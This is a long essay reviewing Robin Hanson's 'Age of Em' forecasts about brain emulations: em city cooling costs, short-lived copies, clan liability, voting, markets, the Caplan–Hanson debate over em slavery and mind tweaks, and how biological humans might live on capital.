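This estimate assumes that the economy doubles every month. If it doubled once a year, which is nearer to Binder's figures for automated industry with present methods, an em would need to run only about 83 times faster than a human to get the same stability. It could work with colleagues 180 kilometres away, and the hour's flight would feel like three and a half days. Ems would still gain from crowding together, but much less than with monthly doubling.

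Dense computers produce a lot of heat. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, calculated how much a city would spend on removing it. Erasing information uses a minimum amount of energy that physics sets, and he expected computers to approach this minimum around 2035. Designers would then turn to reversible computers, which erase very little as long as they run slowly. Suppose a city has N processors running at speed s, so that it gets V = N·s of computing. Each processor costs p. Doubling its speed doubles the energy lost in each operation and also doubles the number of operations, so energy and cooling cost q·s² per processor. The total cost C is

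C = p·N + q·N·s²

and the cost per unit of computing is

C/V = p/s + q·s

The city wastes money on extra processors if it runs them too slowly and on energy if it runs them too fast. The cost is lowest when p = q·s², where the city spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware. A unit of computing then costs 2√(pq) however many units the city buys. This fits the rule that an em's cost is proportional to its speed, because a faster em rents more processors and runs each at the same best speed.

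Hanson then concludes that pipes would fill roughly half of a city's volume, because engineers can imagine many compact ways to bring energy in, but the best way to remove heat on a large scale is still to push cool fluid past the hardware. This step is looser, since a city need not divide its space the way it divides its budget.

Cooling gets harder as a city grows, because a city twice as wide, deep and tall holds eight times the hardware but has only four times the surface for cold water to enter through. Hanson argues that pipes that branch repeatedly can serve every point inside, and that they take up the same additional share of the city's volume each time that volume doubles. If that share were one percentage point, a city a thousand times larger would need about ten points more. He thinks the extra value that people produce in larger cities would easily pay for this, at least where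 there is plenty of cold water or air nearby. In Overcoming Bias' *City Travel Scaling*, he adds that if piping limits the metabolism of large animals, then evolution never found these designs.

A commenter on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, thought there was a good case from thermodynamics that ems would need power and cooling in some form, but that everything else about their cities was too far in the future to predict with confidence. That seems right, since the layout of the cities would depend on prices and technologies that nobody knows yet.

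### Train once, copy many times

A hospital could train twenty ems as surgeons, pick the best and make thousands of copies, so it could afford to spend far more on training than hospitals do today, when each trainee becomes only one surgeon. It would want trainees to vary a lot, because it would copy only the best of them, but it would want working surgeons to be predictable. Hanson therefore expects ems to remember a hard and varied youth followed by calmer years. Children would be rare, and something like celebrities, because so many later copies would remember the same childhood.

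Employers would choose whom to scan in the same way. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred to a thousand people, about as exceptional as Olympic medallists or heads of state. A firm that could copy a worker at any age would also choose the age at which that worker is most productive. Human productivity peaks at around 40 to 50, though the peak age varies with the kind of work. In a passage Alexander quotes, Hanson cites research showing that painters who work by experiment peak at 46 to 52, and those who start from a concept at 24 to 34.

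Hanson expects ems to peak somewhere between 50 years and a few centuries of subjective time. The upper end is a guess, since nobody has seen a mind with two centuries of experience. He expects old ems to decline even though their hardware doesn't age, because old software becomes hard to adapt to new uses, and older people know more but learn new skills less easily. He estimates that a typical career lasts about a subjective century.

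Spurs, short-lived copies of ems, would do much of the daily work. By Hanson's fatigue figures, an hour's work requires six minutes of rest, which a spur that ends after an hour never takes. Skipping sleep and leisure saves much more, because an em who works 12 hours of each subjective day needs hardware for all 24, while a spur copied from a well-rested em needs it only for the working hours. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three.

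Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps for one night. The hospital copies her as she was the next morning, lets the copy operate until it tires, then deletes it and starts another. Whatever the copy learned that day is lost, so spurs suit jobs in which one day's work doesn't build on the last. They'd be much less useful for something like a long research project.

Spurs also make memory a poor guide to how an em has lived. Hanson describes a plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for 20 years. Each morning, his employer makes a thousand copies of him. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor has the rest of the day off. Each day, the copies together spend 2,000 hours on plumbing and 22 hours on everything else, so about 99% of the plumber's existence is work. When an audience member at one of his talks suspected that ems would notice this,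 Hanson agreed that they would know if asked. He compared it to the ways people today persuade themselves to go to work each morning.

When a copy ends, it forgets every conversation it has had, which is hard on colleagues and friends. Hanson's solution is to copy whole teams, whose members work together, find most of their friends and lovers in the team, and end or retire at the same time. Changing speed can also help couples when employers want more of one sex. If they wanted more women, for example, the men could run slowly to save money and speed up to see their partners.

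### Ending a copy or slowing it down

Spurs work only if ems are willing to end. Hanson compares a spur to someone who takes a drug at the start of a party, knowing they won't remember the party the next day. Few such people end the evening thinking they are about to die. He expects ems to see the end of a spur the same way, as a question of "Do I want to remember this?" His argument is that employers will make the most copies of ems who hold this view, not that the view is philosophically correct.

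The prediction needs only a few capable people who feel that way, so it holds even if most of us would be horrified. The comparison with the party is weaker, because the guest will wake up in the same body, while the spur knows that its hardware is about to stop and a different copy will carry on. An em could accept this calmly in the morning and feel differently an hour before the end. Thousands of copies would face the same moment, so employers would quickly find out which people panicked and stop copying them.

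Ems who do mind can retire to a slower speed. Because cost is proportional to speed, an em living at 1% of its working speed pays 1% of the cost. In an extreme example from Alexander, running an em at normal speed costs $100 a year, and the em has saved $10. At a thousandth of normal speed, it needs 10 cents a year. If its savings earn 1% interest, the interest covers this and the em can go on living without touching the $10. It will experience one week for about every 20 calendar years.

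One per cent is a very low return for an economy that doubles every month. At 100% a year, the same $10 would pay for a tenth of normal speed. But slow retirees need more than money, because they depend on a society that changes extremely fast from their point of view. Hanson thinks the em era may last only a year or two before something else replaces it. An em living at a thousandth of human speed would experience two years as about 18 hours, and would then have to hope that whoever came next kept the computers running. An em who worked at a thousand times human speed and retired to a thousandth of that would live at human speed and face the same dangers as biological humans.

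### Clans, crime and theft

Hanson noted in 1994 that copying makes it unclear which copies the courts should punish when one commits a crime. A spur might steal something and end an hour later, leaving nobody to imprison. Hanson proposes holding the whole copy clan liable, which would lead the clan to watch its members. The clan would also watch them to protect its reputation, because an employer who hears about one dishonest copy will wonder about all the others.

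A clan can also pay to train one member and share the earnings of that member's copies. It can buy shares in the firms where many members work, so that it gains when those firms do well. It can advise members from the experience of millions of copies who faced the same choice. Alexander imagines a copy of Elon Musk looking up how often copies of Taylor Swift say yes to a date with him. In politics, a clan could send one member to represent the rest. Hanson expects members to trust their clans more than we trust our families. He thinks this would lead clans to favour their own members in hiring and promotion, so firms would need strong rules against it.

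Clan liability fits a spur well, since it split from its original only hours earlier, but it fits less well for copies that parted a subjective century ago and have lived different lives since. Hanson thinks it is unclear whether copies lose their shared identity gradually or at a definite point, but a court would need to choose a cutoff.

Spurs could make some legal work easier. A police spur could read somebody's private records, report only the crimes it found, and then end. Courts could use saved copies of a defendant to learn what the defendant knew or intended at the time. Hanson also suggests a way to check a leader's claim based on secret information. You and the president each put a copy into a sealed computer, where the president's copy explains everything to yours. Your copy can send out only a yes or a no, which tells you whether the reasons would have persuaded you. A president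 who is good at misleading people could presumably mislead your copy too, and it couldn't check the story with anyone else.

Ems would fear the theft of a mind more than the loss of one copy. A thief could torture the stolen copy, question it, or put a million more to work in competition with the clan that paid for the training. Hanson thought in 1994 that ems might prefer physical bodies for this reason, with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in. Some ems might remove the motive for theft by letting anyone copy and run them for free, with a few restrictions. Every employer could then hire these "open source" ems for the cost of hardware, and other ems could charge more only to the extent that they did the job better. (Whether employers could own ems, or alter them with mind tweaks, is a separate question.)

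### Votes

When one person can become a million people overnight, "one person, one vote" gives power to whoever can afford the most copies. In *Ideas wanted*, the Future of Humanity Institute asked readers of the forum Less Wrong for suggestions, including on whether such a world could or should preserve democracy. The problem is worse because ems can run at different speeds. The hardware that runs a thousand ems at a thousand times human speed could instead run a million ems at human speed, so a clan could multiply its votes by a thousand without spending more.

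Hanson suggests weighting each vote by the voter's speed. The thousand fast ems and the million slow ones would then have the same number of votes, and a clan would gain nothing by slowing its members down. But somebody would have to monitor every em's speed, since voters could speed up for election day. Hanson accepts that this monitoring would be intrusive.

A more basic difficulty is that if votes are proportional to speed, and speed to spending on hardware, then votes are proportional to money. Bosses would outvote their subordinates, and retirees would have little say. In the 2012 talk, Hanson projected that the richest person would own about 3% of the world's wealth, compared with 0.02% at the time, because ems don't die and leave their fortunes to less capable heirs. Speed-weighted voting solves the problem of copies but gives up much of what people value in democracy. Even with this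 rule, Hanson expects shifting alliances of clans to dominate the politics of firms and cities, with high lobbying costs.

Hanson doubts that ems would mind a less democratic society as much as we would. People in poor countries today put more weight on tradition, religion and trust in authority than people in rich ones, and he thinks most farmers in the past did too. Ems would also earn subsistence wages, so he expects their values to move back in that direction. But he says people became more liberal as they grew rich because they stopped fearing the threats behind the old social pressures. Ems would live in beautiful virtual worlds without hunger or disease, so it is unclear whether poverty would affect their values the way failed harvests affected those of farmers.

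### Auctions, betting markets and the case for efficiency

Hanson expects ems to make many shared decisions through markets. In a prediction market, traders might buy and sell a ticket that pays $1 if a new cooling system is ready by June. A price of 70 cents can be read as a 70% chance that it will be. Anyone who knows better can make money by trading, which moves the price towards their estimate. A sponsor can subsidise the market to attract traders to questions that would otherwise interest nobody.

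A decision market uses such bets to compare choices. Suppose a city is thinking of building a second cooling system. Traders bet on next year's rents in two markets, one for if the city builds the system and one for if it doesn't. Once the city decides, it cancels and refunds the bets in the market for the option it rejected. If traders expect higher rents with the system than without it, the city has a reason to build. The prices don't show whether the city should want higher rents. Hanson suggests that competitive cities and clans might commit to decisions that raise profit or long-term influence.

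Combinatorial auctions deal with goods that are worth more together. Suppose a firm would pay $10 for two neighbouring floors of a building but has no use for one alone. A second bidder would pay $6 for the lower floor, and a third would pay $3 for the upper one. If the city sells the floors separately, the firm may win only one, which is useless to it. In a combinatorial auction, the firm can bid for the pair, and the auctioneer looks for the set of bids with the highest total. The firm's $10 bid beats the other two bids' total of $9, so the firm gets both floors.

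An em city would have to coordinate many resources, because a rack of computers is useless without power, cooling, structural support and fast connections to the right neighbours. Hanson thinks auctions for bundles of these resources could do this without giving a central planner much discretion, which would leave less to lobby for. Finding the best combination of bids quickly becomes hard, because each extra item doubles the number of possible bundles.

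Hanson expects these institutions to spread through competition among firms that can copy their best teams. He also thinks people today can keep bad habits because they are rich, and that ems living close to subsistence could not. Alexander says it is dangerous for a forecaster to assume that people will converge on the best institutions, and compares this assumption to Watkins's reasoning about the letters C, X and Q.

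The assumption is likely to fail where a change helps only if many people adopt it together. Dropping C might save everyone some effort, but a writer who drops it alone only confuses readers, so nobody gains by going first. A commenter on Overcoming Bias gave a similar example from a hardware shop, where a quarter-inch nut is valuable because there are quarter-inch bolts, and metric and imperial parts each depend on their own kind. One firm can adopt spurs and fast managers by itself and profit at once, so the case that competition would spread them is strong. A firm could also run a prediction market on its own projects. But voting rules, clan liability and auctions for city land require a whole city to agree, including those who do well under the existing rules.

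Competition also takes time to work. If the economy doubles every month for two years, an average firm doubles 24 times. A firm that grows 10% faster doubles about 26 times, so its size relative to the average firm grows roughly fivefold. That would change which firms matter but wouldn't eliminate every firm with slightly worse methods. Selection among cities would be weaker still. Hanson expects only a few large ones, and a year or two of competition among so few would leave little chance for bad city governments to fail or good ones to spread.

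## Would emulated workers be free, enslaved or altered?

The ems in Hanson's firms and cities own property, change jobs and decide whether to copy themselves. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, doubts that they would have these freedoms. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, a post on his blog Bet On It, he starts from Hanson's premise that a tiny, hand-picked sample of humanity would supply nearly all ems. He argues that employers would pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. He thinks employers would also threaten ems with hunger, exhaustion, pain and sudden death, and carry out the threats often enough to make them credible. Having no body wouldn't protect an em, since whoever runs the emulation controls the signals that reach its brain.

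Caplan wrote on Econlib that if ems would be robot-like, at least 90% of the book's details are wrong. Hanson infers what ems would do from what people do, which fails if ems are very unlike most people. After checking five pages, Caplan lowered the figure to 80%. Hanson did his own count in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. Of the 23 passages Caplan quoted, Hanson set aside two as misreadings, one as a quibble over a word and one because Caplan couldn't judge it. He counted Caplan as disagreeing with 12 of the other 19, or 63%. Six of those disagreements came from Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like, and without them the figure would have been 31%.

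This count only partly supports Hanson's view that docility matters little for most of the book. Two more disagreements rest on Caplan's view that ems would own nothing, so 8 of the 19 claims (42%) depend on whether ems are docile slaves. But the sample covered only three of the book's six parts, and claims about heat or signal delay would hold for slaves and free workers alike.

### Does fear make people productive?

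Hanson took the objection about pain more seriously than most of Caplan's others. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, he wrote that he had never claimed that ems would not be slaves, only that nobody had given a good reason to expect most of them to be. Most people in history were not slaves, even where competition was strong. According to the research he had read on motivating workers, threats of pain help only with the most routine physical labour. Employers who need creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly rely on other motives. Hanson thinks the best analogy for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and he doubts that torture would make those people more productive in the long run.

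Caplan replied on Econlib that he believes harsh treatment can make workers productive if they can't quit. He says the research covers workers who are free to leave, so an employer who hurts them loses them, while an owner doesn't have that worry. His example is the Soviet nuclear programme, whose leading scientists feared execution if they failed and built a bomb quickly. He agrees with Hanson that Soviet and Nazi camps produced little, but says their main aim was to crush hated enemies.

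The Soviet example shows that frightened people can do complex work, but not that they did it better than willing people would have. American scientists who were free to resign had built a bomb four years earlier, and the Soviet team had stolen information about the American design.

Hanson then summarised some of the literature on slavery in *The Future of Slavery*. He splits ownership of a person into separate rights over that person's pain, actions and income. An owner who holds all three uses pain to force people to do particular tasks they dislike, such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Domestic slaves and slaves whose work needed judgement decided many details of the job, rarely suffered deliberate pain, and kept some of what they earned. In the cities of the American South, many slaves paid their owner a fixed sum plus a share of their income. Some owners sold slaves their freedom,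 often on credit.

Most em jobs would be complex, so Hanson expects full control to be inefficient for most of them, though he accepts that it would probably be profitable in some parts of a very large economy. Where it isn't profitable, an employer could get nearly the same result from a free em who owes money. He admits that ems would be easier to watch than people and would find it harder to escape, which would make full control easier.

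Bradley Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, found errors in the survey. Hanson had put slaves at about 10% of the population of the US South, but they made up at least 25% in Tennessee and as much as 57% in South Carolina. Hanson had also wondered whether poor credit markets explained why southern owners did not turn their slaves into debtors, although he thought it more plausible that plantations got more work out of full control. Hansen points out that slave buyers had well-developed credit markets. That leaves Hanson's second explanation, which supports Caplan on cotton but doesn't affect the claim about complex jobs, where the historical evidence seems to support Hanson.

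Another argument against slavery, which Slate Star Codex attributes to Hanson, is that there is little advantage in enslaving someone you could hire at subsistence pay. The contract lawyer in the earlier example spends $2,000 of her $8,000 wage on comforts. An owner who took away those comforts would save at most $2,000, and would have to pay for any monitoring and punishment out of that. If wages had already fallen so low that fewer comforts meant less work, the owner would gain nothing by cutting them.

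A reader of Hanson's survey added that if ems earn 0.1% more than subsistence, monitoring that costs 0.1% of an em's upkeep uses up the owner's whole gain. The reader also noted that with margins this thin, whichever arrangement produces more output will win. Low wages therefore remove the motive of taking a worker's pay, but they make even a small effect of coercion on productivity decisive. If fear raised the lawyer's output by 5%, her owner would gain $400 a year and could undercut every free lawyer in the trade. If fear lowered it by 5%, slavery would die out in that trade without any law against it.

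### Caplan's restatement

Hanson complained that Caplan kept pointing to the literature instead of giving an argument. In July 2016, Caplan gave one. He first denied having said that all ems would be slaves, but he did think a large majority effectively would be, with little human personality.

He argues that most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not protect them. The humans who made the first ems would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, and with no moral or legal barrier they would do whatever was profitable. The only selfish reason to treat workers leniently is uncertainty about what they can do, and copying would remove that uncertainty. Humans would then stay in control, because ems bred for docility would not organise a rebellion, and treating them kindly would cost more and more as their numbers grew.

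The most original claim is about what an owner knows of his workers' ability. An owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine slaves in ten. If he sets the quota low, able slaves can meet it without trying hard. Caplan thinks this is why historical owners added rewards to their threats. The owner of an em could instead make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and record the results. Suppose the test copies of an insurance clerk settle 100 claims a day. Every other copy has the same ability, so one that settles 70 is probably slacking, and the owner can punish it without losing a worker that was doing its best.

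This would work for insurance claims, but less well for jobs that keep changing. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, objected that tasks would have to stay uniform over long periods of em time. An owner who checks once a day on an em running at a thousand times human speed leaves it unchecked for almost three years of its own time. McCluskey compares its position to that of sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner would need em managers, and McCluskey expects them to sympathize with their staff as human managers do. Caplan says elsewhere that plantation owners selected overseers for their lack of sympathy, and em owners could select managers the same way. But he has no answer for work without a known quota, such as an unsolved research problem.

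Caplan argued in a further Econlib post (2016) that docile slaves are more profitable because the owner doesn't have to spend resources on scaring them. He wrote that slave owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason, and that brain emulation would be a quicker way to make slaves docile. Hanson replied in an addition to *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could outrank every other trait only if rebellions were frequent and costly. If they were, slaves would be expensive to keep. If owners prevented rebellions by choosing extremely docile workers, they would give up people who think carefully and take the initiative. Either way, he argued, free workers would have an advantage.

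Hanson's survey found no data on docility itself. Buyers in the US South paid more for slaves with artisan skills, and for a guarantee that a slave would not fall ill or run away. The extra paid for the guarantee against running away looks somewhat like a price for docility, though Hanson doesn't treat it as one. He also looked at personality research, which groups docility with passivity. Passive people tend to be more neurotic, more agreeable and less open to new ideas, and of these tendencies only agreeableness is associated with better performance in most jobs today.

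Such averages are weak evidence about ems, because a firm needs only one brilliant and obedient engineer to copy, even if brilliant people are usually difficult. Hanson makes a stronger argument when he asks Caplan to name any highly productive workers who are robot-like, meaning that they never disagree with each other and have almost no personality. Caplan's restatement names none. Hanson does allow that ems might be somewhat more submissive and hard-working than we are. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and we still understand them by analogy with people today. The evidence on productivity therefore suggests that ems would work very hard and put up with a lot, but have a psychology we would recognise.

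### Would anyone see ems as people?

Caplan's complaint about philosophy bears on what the law would protect, which is a separate question from what makes a worker productive. Hanson says he leaves aside whether ems are conscious. Caplan thinks he only pretends to, and tacitly assumes that ems are as human as you or me. In a shorter assessment, *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan estimates that only about 2% of the book is about biological humans, and says a truly undecided author would have given them about half. Hanson also calls ems his readers' "descendants", a word that Caplan would reserve for biological humans, as he believes almost everyone else would.

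Hanson answered that this was a complaint about language and emphasis. He said he was applying the human sciences to ems, and that a book that kept replacing "people" with a careful phrase about machines would be unreadable. He added that very little happens to biological humans during the em era, so equal coverage would have made for a very short book. Caplan found this bizarre, because in Hanson's account those humans become fabulously rich almost overnight. He wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have and what would become of religion.

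Caplan is right about the emphasis, but the forecasts could still be right, since an employer needs only an em that does the job. Consciousness still matters to the forecasts because ems can keep their wages or quit their jobs only if voters and judges let them, and that depends on what people believe about ems. Hanson assumes that most people will accept ems as something close to human, which social science can test.

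Caplan expects people to treat ems worse than animals, and more like videogame characters. As evidence, he cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change once they learn that someone who looks human is a machine inside. A reader objected that television plots are extremely weak evidence, and recalled a story in which a man feels terrible guilt for hurting a small robot that shrieks.

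Hanson looked for better evidence in a 2007 survey by Gray and colleagues. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), the survey found that people judge a mind on two scales. One, called agency, is about how well it can make plans and carry them out, and the other, called experience, is about how much it can feel. Hanson's *Philosophy Vs. Duck Tests* reports that about 2,400 people compared 13 characters on 18 mental capacities, and that a single factor explained 88% of the variation in their answers. He concludes that people judge minds by adding up surface clues, as in the duck test, rather than by applying subtle theories. Ems would be more articulate and expressive than most humans, so they should score well on such a test.

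He offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that a larger survey, with characters like the robots of *Westworld*, would confirm this, but Caplan declined. In a second post on Econlib (2017), Caplan pointed out that the one robot in the survey scored almost zero on experience, lower than a dead body. But that robot, Kismet, communicated through gaze, facial expressions and babbling, so people had good reason to rate it low. Its score is a poor guide to how they would rate a machine that could describe its childhood. Caplan was willing to bet up to $500 that an em would score below 0.6 on a scale where a fetus gets about 0.5.

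A later survey, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022), came closer to testing this by questioning 1,232 Americans in late 2021. Moral concern for exact digital copies of human brains averaged 3.33, compared with 2.46 for AI characters in videogames, which contradicts Caplan's comparison. About 82% agreed that sentient AIs should be protected from people who would intentionally hurt them, which favours Hanson on the question of pain. But 80% also agreed that AIs should be subservient to humans, and only 37% supported legal rights for sentient AIs, which favours Caplan on the question of freedom.

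Caplan doubts that survey answers predict behaviour at all, because most people who endorse vegetarianism don't practise it. On Econlib (2017), he instead proposed bets that no country with more than 10 million people would give any AI the right to quit its job, and that the United States would not extend the 13th Amendment, which abolished slavery, to AIs. These bets would test legal protection better than a questionnaire, but most AIs are not emulations, and people may feel differently about a copy of someone they knew.

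Attitudes could also change once ems could speak for themselves. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) cites an experiment by Allen and Caviola in which people's moral concern rose significantly after a brief conversation with a language model that had been instructed to argue that harming digital humans would be as bad as harming ordinary ones. This supports Hanson if owners let their ems talk to the public. Many people would rather the problem never arose. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that 66% of Americans supported a ban on developing sentient AI in a late 2024 survey.

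Hanson also argues in *Caplan Debate Status* that, because early scanning would destroy the brain, the first people scanned must regard ems as human and expect decent treatment, unless they are killed against their will. He expects these first volunteers to be high earners at the peak of their careers, in a world that forbids slavery, so they could insist on good terms before agreeing.

This makes it likely that the first ems would start out free. Whether they stayed free would depend on courts later enforcing the terms and on nobody stealing a copy. Hanson grants that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole slave sector. Like a limit on copying, legal protection could therefore be undermined by a single country without it, which could supply as many enslaved workers as its hardware could run.

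### Stimulants, castration and the reward switch

Scott Alexander worries that workers could be controlled without threats, by altering their minds. Hanson suggests in the book that competitive ems may suppress their sexuality with mind tweaks that have effects like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch. Alexander replies on Slate Star Codex that he could do this today with a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil, and that he expects it to happen about ten minutes after ems arrive.

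Tweaks could go much further than drugs. A pill affects the whole body, while a tweak could act on one small region of the brain. Researchers could test a tweak on thousands of copies of the same person and restore any it damaged from a backup. Stimulants such as Adderall already help people concentrate. Addiction and harm to health are the main limits on their use, but neither would matter much to an employer of ems. Alexander therefore expects ems to be permanently stimulated, with a higher dose for any whose mind begins to drift.

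Alexander is more worried about wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres, which the book never mentions. A boss who controlled an employee's reward centre could keep the employee from ever having, or wanting, a thought about anything but the task at hand. He considers this a more abject condition than slavery, and a step towards an economy that no longer needs people.

A reward switch would also weaken Hanson's case against slavery, which relies on the difficulty of motivating people who have no choice. But employers would still need to know when to use the switch, just as they now need to know what to pay bonuses for. A programmer whose boss rewards her for every bug she fixes will come to love fixing bugs, and may never look for the design error that keeps producing them.

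Hanson responded in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander underrated the usefulness of ordinary human behaviour. Breaks raise productivity even among well-motivated workers. A wandering mind neglects the task at hand but may notice a hidden problem or opportunity. Workers who only do what is in front of them often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and attend to office politics, and love and sex help to form relationships. These habits developed because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects employers to try adapting them before considering removing them. He gives the example of Alexander himself, who worked full-time as a psychiatrist and wrote long, careful essays in his free time. Hanson doubts that drugs to make him forget sex and concentrate harder would have increased his output.

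The evidence about breaks comes from unmodified brains, and a tweak that prevented fatigue would remove much of the need for rest. Office politics is also a doubtful example, since a worker can win a promotion that way without producing more for the firm. Hanson's spurs are a further difficulty, because a spur that ends after an hour needs no holiday, lover or office allies. Giving it a heavy dose of stimulant might therefore benefit its employer at no loss.

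Alexander's forecast therefore seems most plausible for spurs on short, well-defined jobs. Hanson's fits the long-lived ems that employers copy to make spurs, because those ems must keep learning, notice when a plan is going wrong and get along with a team for decades. But Hanson expects spurs to do much of the daily work, so a large share of em life could look the way Alexander fears even if Hanson is right about the long-lived ems.

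The balance might also shift over time. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that a tweak that let an em do the same work with 10% less processing could take over an entire industry, and that its inventors could get rich by charging 5% of the wages. Such rewards would lead many people to look for tweaks. Hanson defends his view only for the early em era, which might be short because researchers would be running at a thousand times human speed.

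### Is it a bad outcome?

Surveys and productivity figures don't settle whether any of this would be wrong. Caplan expects slavery, but one can accept that forecast and still reject his moral judgment of it. He calls the scenario a "great outcome" if ems are not conscious, because humans would be safe and fabulously rich while ems felt no more than paper does in a shredder. If ems are conscious, he thinks their lives would be hard, if not hellish.

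Readers of his blog asked how an em could be a perfect substitute for a human mind without being conscious, and one argued that it must be conscious if torture can reveal its abilities. That doesn't strictly follow, because an accurate emulation would respond to a pain signal as the original person would, whether or not it felt the pain. But an owner therefore couldn't tell from an em's behaviour whether the punishment hurt, so anyone less sure than Caplan that ems feel nothing has a strong reason not to test them this way.

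An em on stimulants whose reward centre is kept active might suffer very little, so Hanson and Alexander's disagreement is about something other than suffering. Hanson accuses Alexander of finding value only in sex, leisure and idle thought, when many of the people we most admire are workaholics. This is a fair reply to the complaint that ems would work too much, but not to the complaint that employers could control how much ems love their work. A surgeon who operates 70 hours a week because she loves it can lose interest and do something else, but an em whose employer sets how much it loves surgery can't, even if both perform the same number of operations and say they are happy.

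## What would happen to biological humans?

Biological humans would lose their wages early in the em era, whether ems were free or enslaved, because running an em would cost less than a person needs to live on. In a talk on the book, Hanson says humans "must retire all at once". He still expects them to grow very rich as a group, because they start out owning all the capital.

### Living on capital

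Most of an em's earnings go to whoever owns the computers, power stations and loans it pays for. The contract lawyer in the earlier example earns $8,000 and spends $6,000 of it on hardware, energy and loan payments. A human who holds shares in those assets gets part of that money without working.

In 1994, Hanson argued that most people who stayed biological would be better off if they held similar mixes of capital, including shares in firms that lend to ems, and if a large enough part of em wages went towards repaying loans. He thought lenders could collect enough if the law allowed strict measures, such as refusing credit to an em when another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted, or lending only to the family as a whole.

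If the economy doubles every month, it will be 4,096 (2^12) times as large after a year. A $10,000 portfolio that keeps pace would grow to about $41 million, but people without assets would get none of these investment gains.

People also need money to live on while their investments grow. Suppose two people each spend $2,500 at the start of every month, and whatever they leave invested doubles by the start of the next. One begins with $6,000. She has $7,000 after a month, $9,000 after two, and about $4.1 million after a year. The other begins with $4,000, has $3,000 after a month and $1,000 after two, and can't pay for the third. Anyone who starts with less than $5,000 eventually runs out. If the economy doubled only once a year, which is closer to Binder's estimates, a person spending at the same rate would need about $43,000 to avoid running out.

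Caplan doubts that ems would make the world economy double every month. On Econlib, he called one in a million a generous estimate of the chance, arguing that each increase in speed runs into new bottlenecks. If he is right, people would need much larger savings to live through the transition.

Keeping pace also depends on which assets people own. A bond that pays 5% a year turns $100 into $105, while the economy grows 4,096-fold in that time. Land beside an em city could become extremely valuable, but a house far from any em city might gain little. Hanson warned in 1994 that tax laws encourage people to put too much of their wealth into real estate.

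Humans could grow rich while their share of the world's wealth shrank. If their wealth doubled 11 times while the economy doubled 12 times, they would be 2,048 times richer, but their share of all wealth would have halved. Hanson told readers who didn't want to be copied to get used to the idea of leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage".

### Arranging it in advance

In his 1994 essay, Hanson advised people who might live to see the transition to spread their savings over mutual funds, real estate and other assets, to look for ways to sell part of their future wages, and to save more if they could do neither. In a footnote, he recommended the same strategy in case AI arrives before ems.

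To sell future wages, a nurse might give up 10% of her pay for life in exchange for shares in a global fund. If nursing wages collapsed, the buyer would bear the loss on that 10% and she would keep the shares. She would need to sell well before a collapse looked imminent, because only someone who thought it unlikely would buy.

Hanson has since proposed a form of insurance that needs no insurance company. It starts with a precise definition of the disaster, such as the proportion of people in the labour force falling from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years, before a given date. Somebody then sets aside shares in a global fund and splits each one into two tickets, one that becomes the share if the disaster happens by that date and one that becomes the share if it doesn't. Nobody can default on the payout, because the shares are already set aside. Workers buy the disaster tickets, and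 investors who think the risk is small buy the others. If a share costs $100 and its disaster ticket costs $2, traders put the risk at roughly 2%.

Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year, which buys a payout of one year's wages. That is ample if the invested payout doubles every month, but if it doubles only once a year, someone spending $30,000 a year would run out after about 20 months. A cautious worker should therefore buy more than Hanson's figure suggests. The larger obstacle is persuading people to buy any insurance. Hanson complained that he knew many people who worried about AI but had yet to persuade one of them to pursue the plan, and he thought regulations might prevent the sale of such tickets to workers.

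Governments could instead tax ems, as Hanson recommends, and pay the people who lose their wages. Total wealth would still grow faster than in a world without ems. But politicians would have to work out who had lost, and they have often failed to make such deals. Hanson also noted that, if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Ems would also crowd into a few cities, so most countries would have hardly any to tax, whereas a shareholder can own part of an em city from anywhere.

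Living on government payments could also change how people spend their time. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, suggested on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many citizens would become something like full-time activists, because the only way left to get ahead would be to persuade the government to give their group more. People with their own capital would need to do this less, though they would still depend on the government to enforce their claims to it.

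In the talk, Hanson says that some places have made such sharing arrangements in the past and others haven't, and he expects the same in future. People with no capital, insurance or help would starve.

### Would ems respect human property?

All this wealth depends on ems continuing to honour human claims to it. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans become the retirees of the em world, in a passage of the book that he defended on Overcoming Bias. He thinks ems may be reluctant to rob or exterminate humans if both groups rely on the same legal, financial and political systems, and if many ems keep social ties to humans. A rich em who helped cancel human shareholdings would weaken the laws that protect its own. Retired ems would have another reason to object because, like humans, they would live on savings and think more slowly than working ems.

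In the talk, Hanson compares biological humans to pensioners. He thinks we don't kill pensioners and take their savings partly because we like some of them and partly because doing so would threaten institutions that we also depend on. In 1994, he used the example of short people deciding to kill all the tall people. Short people have reason not to, because they know that blond people might be next and some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he advised letting ems live, work and borrow among humans. He thought it especially unwise to tax ems heavily or treat them as property.

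By this standard, the world of the book looks dangerous. Its ems live in cities where the air may be toxic to humans, and they think about a thousand times faster than humans do. If a human takes a minute to answer a question, the em experiences a wait of almost 17 hours, which would make friendship difficult. On the other hand, nearly all ems would be copies of a few hundred scanned people and would remember a human childhood, so they might still sympathize with humans after such friendships had ended.

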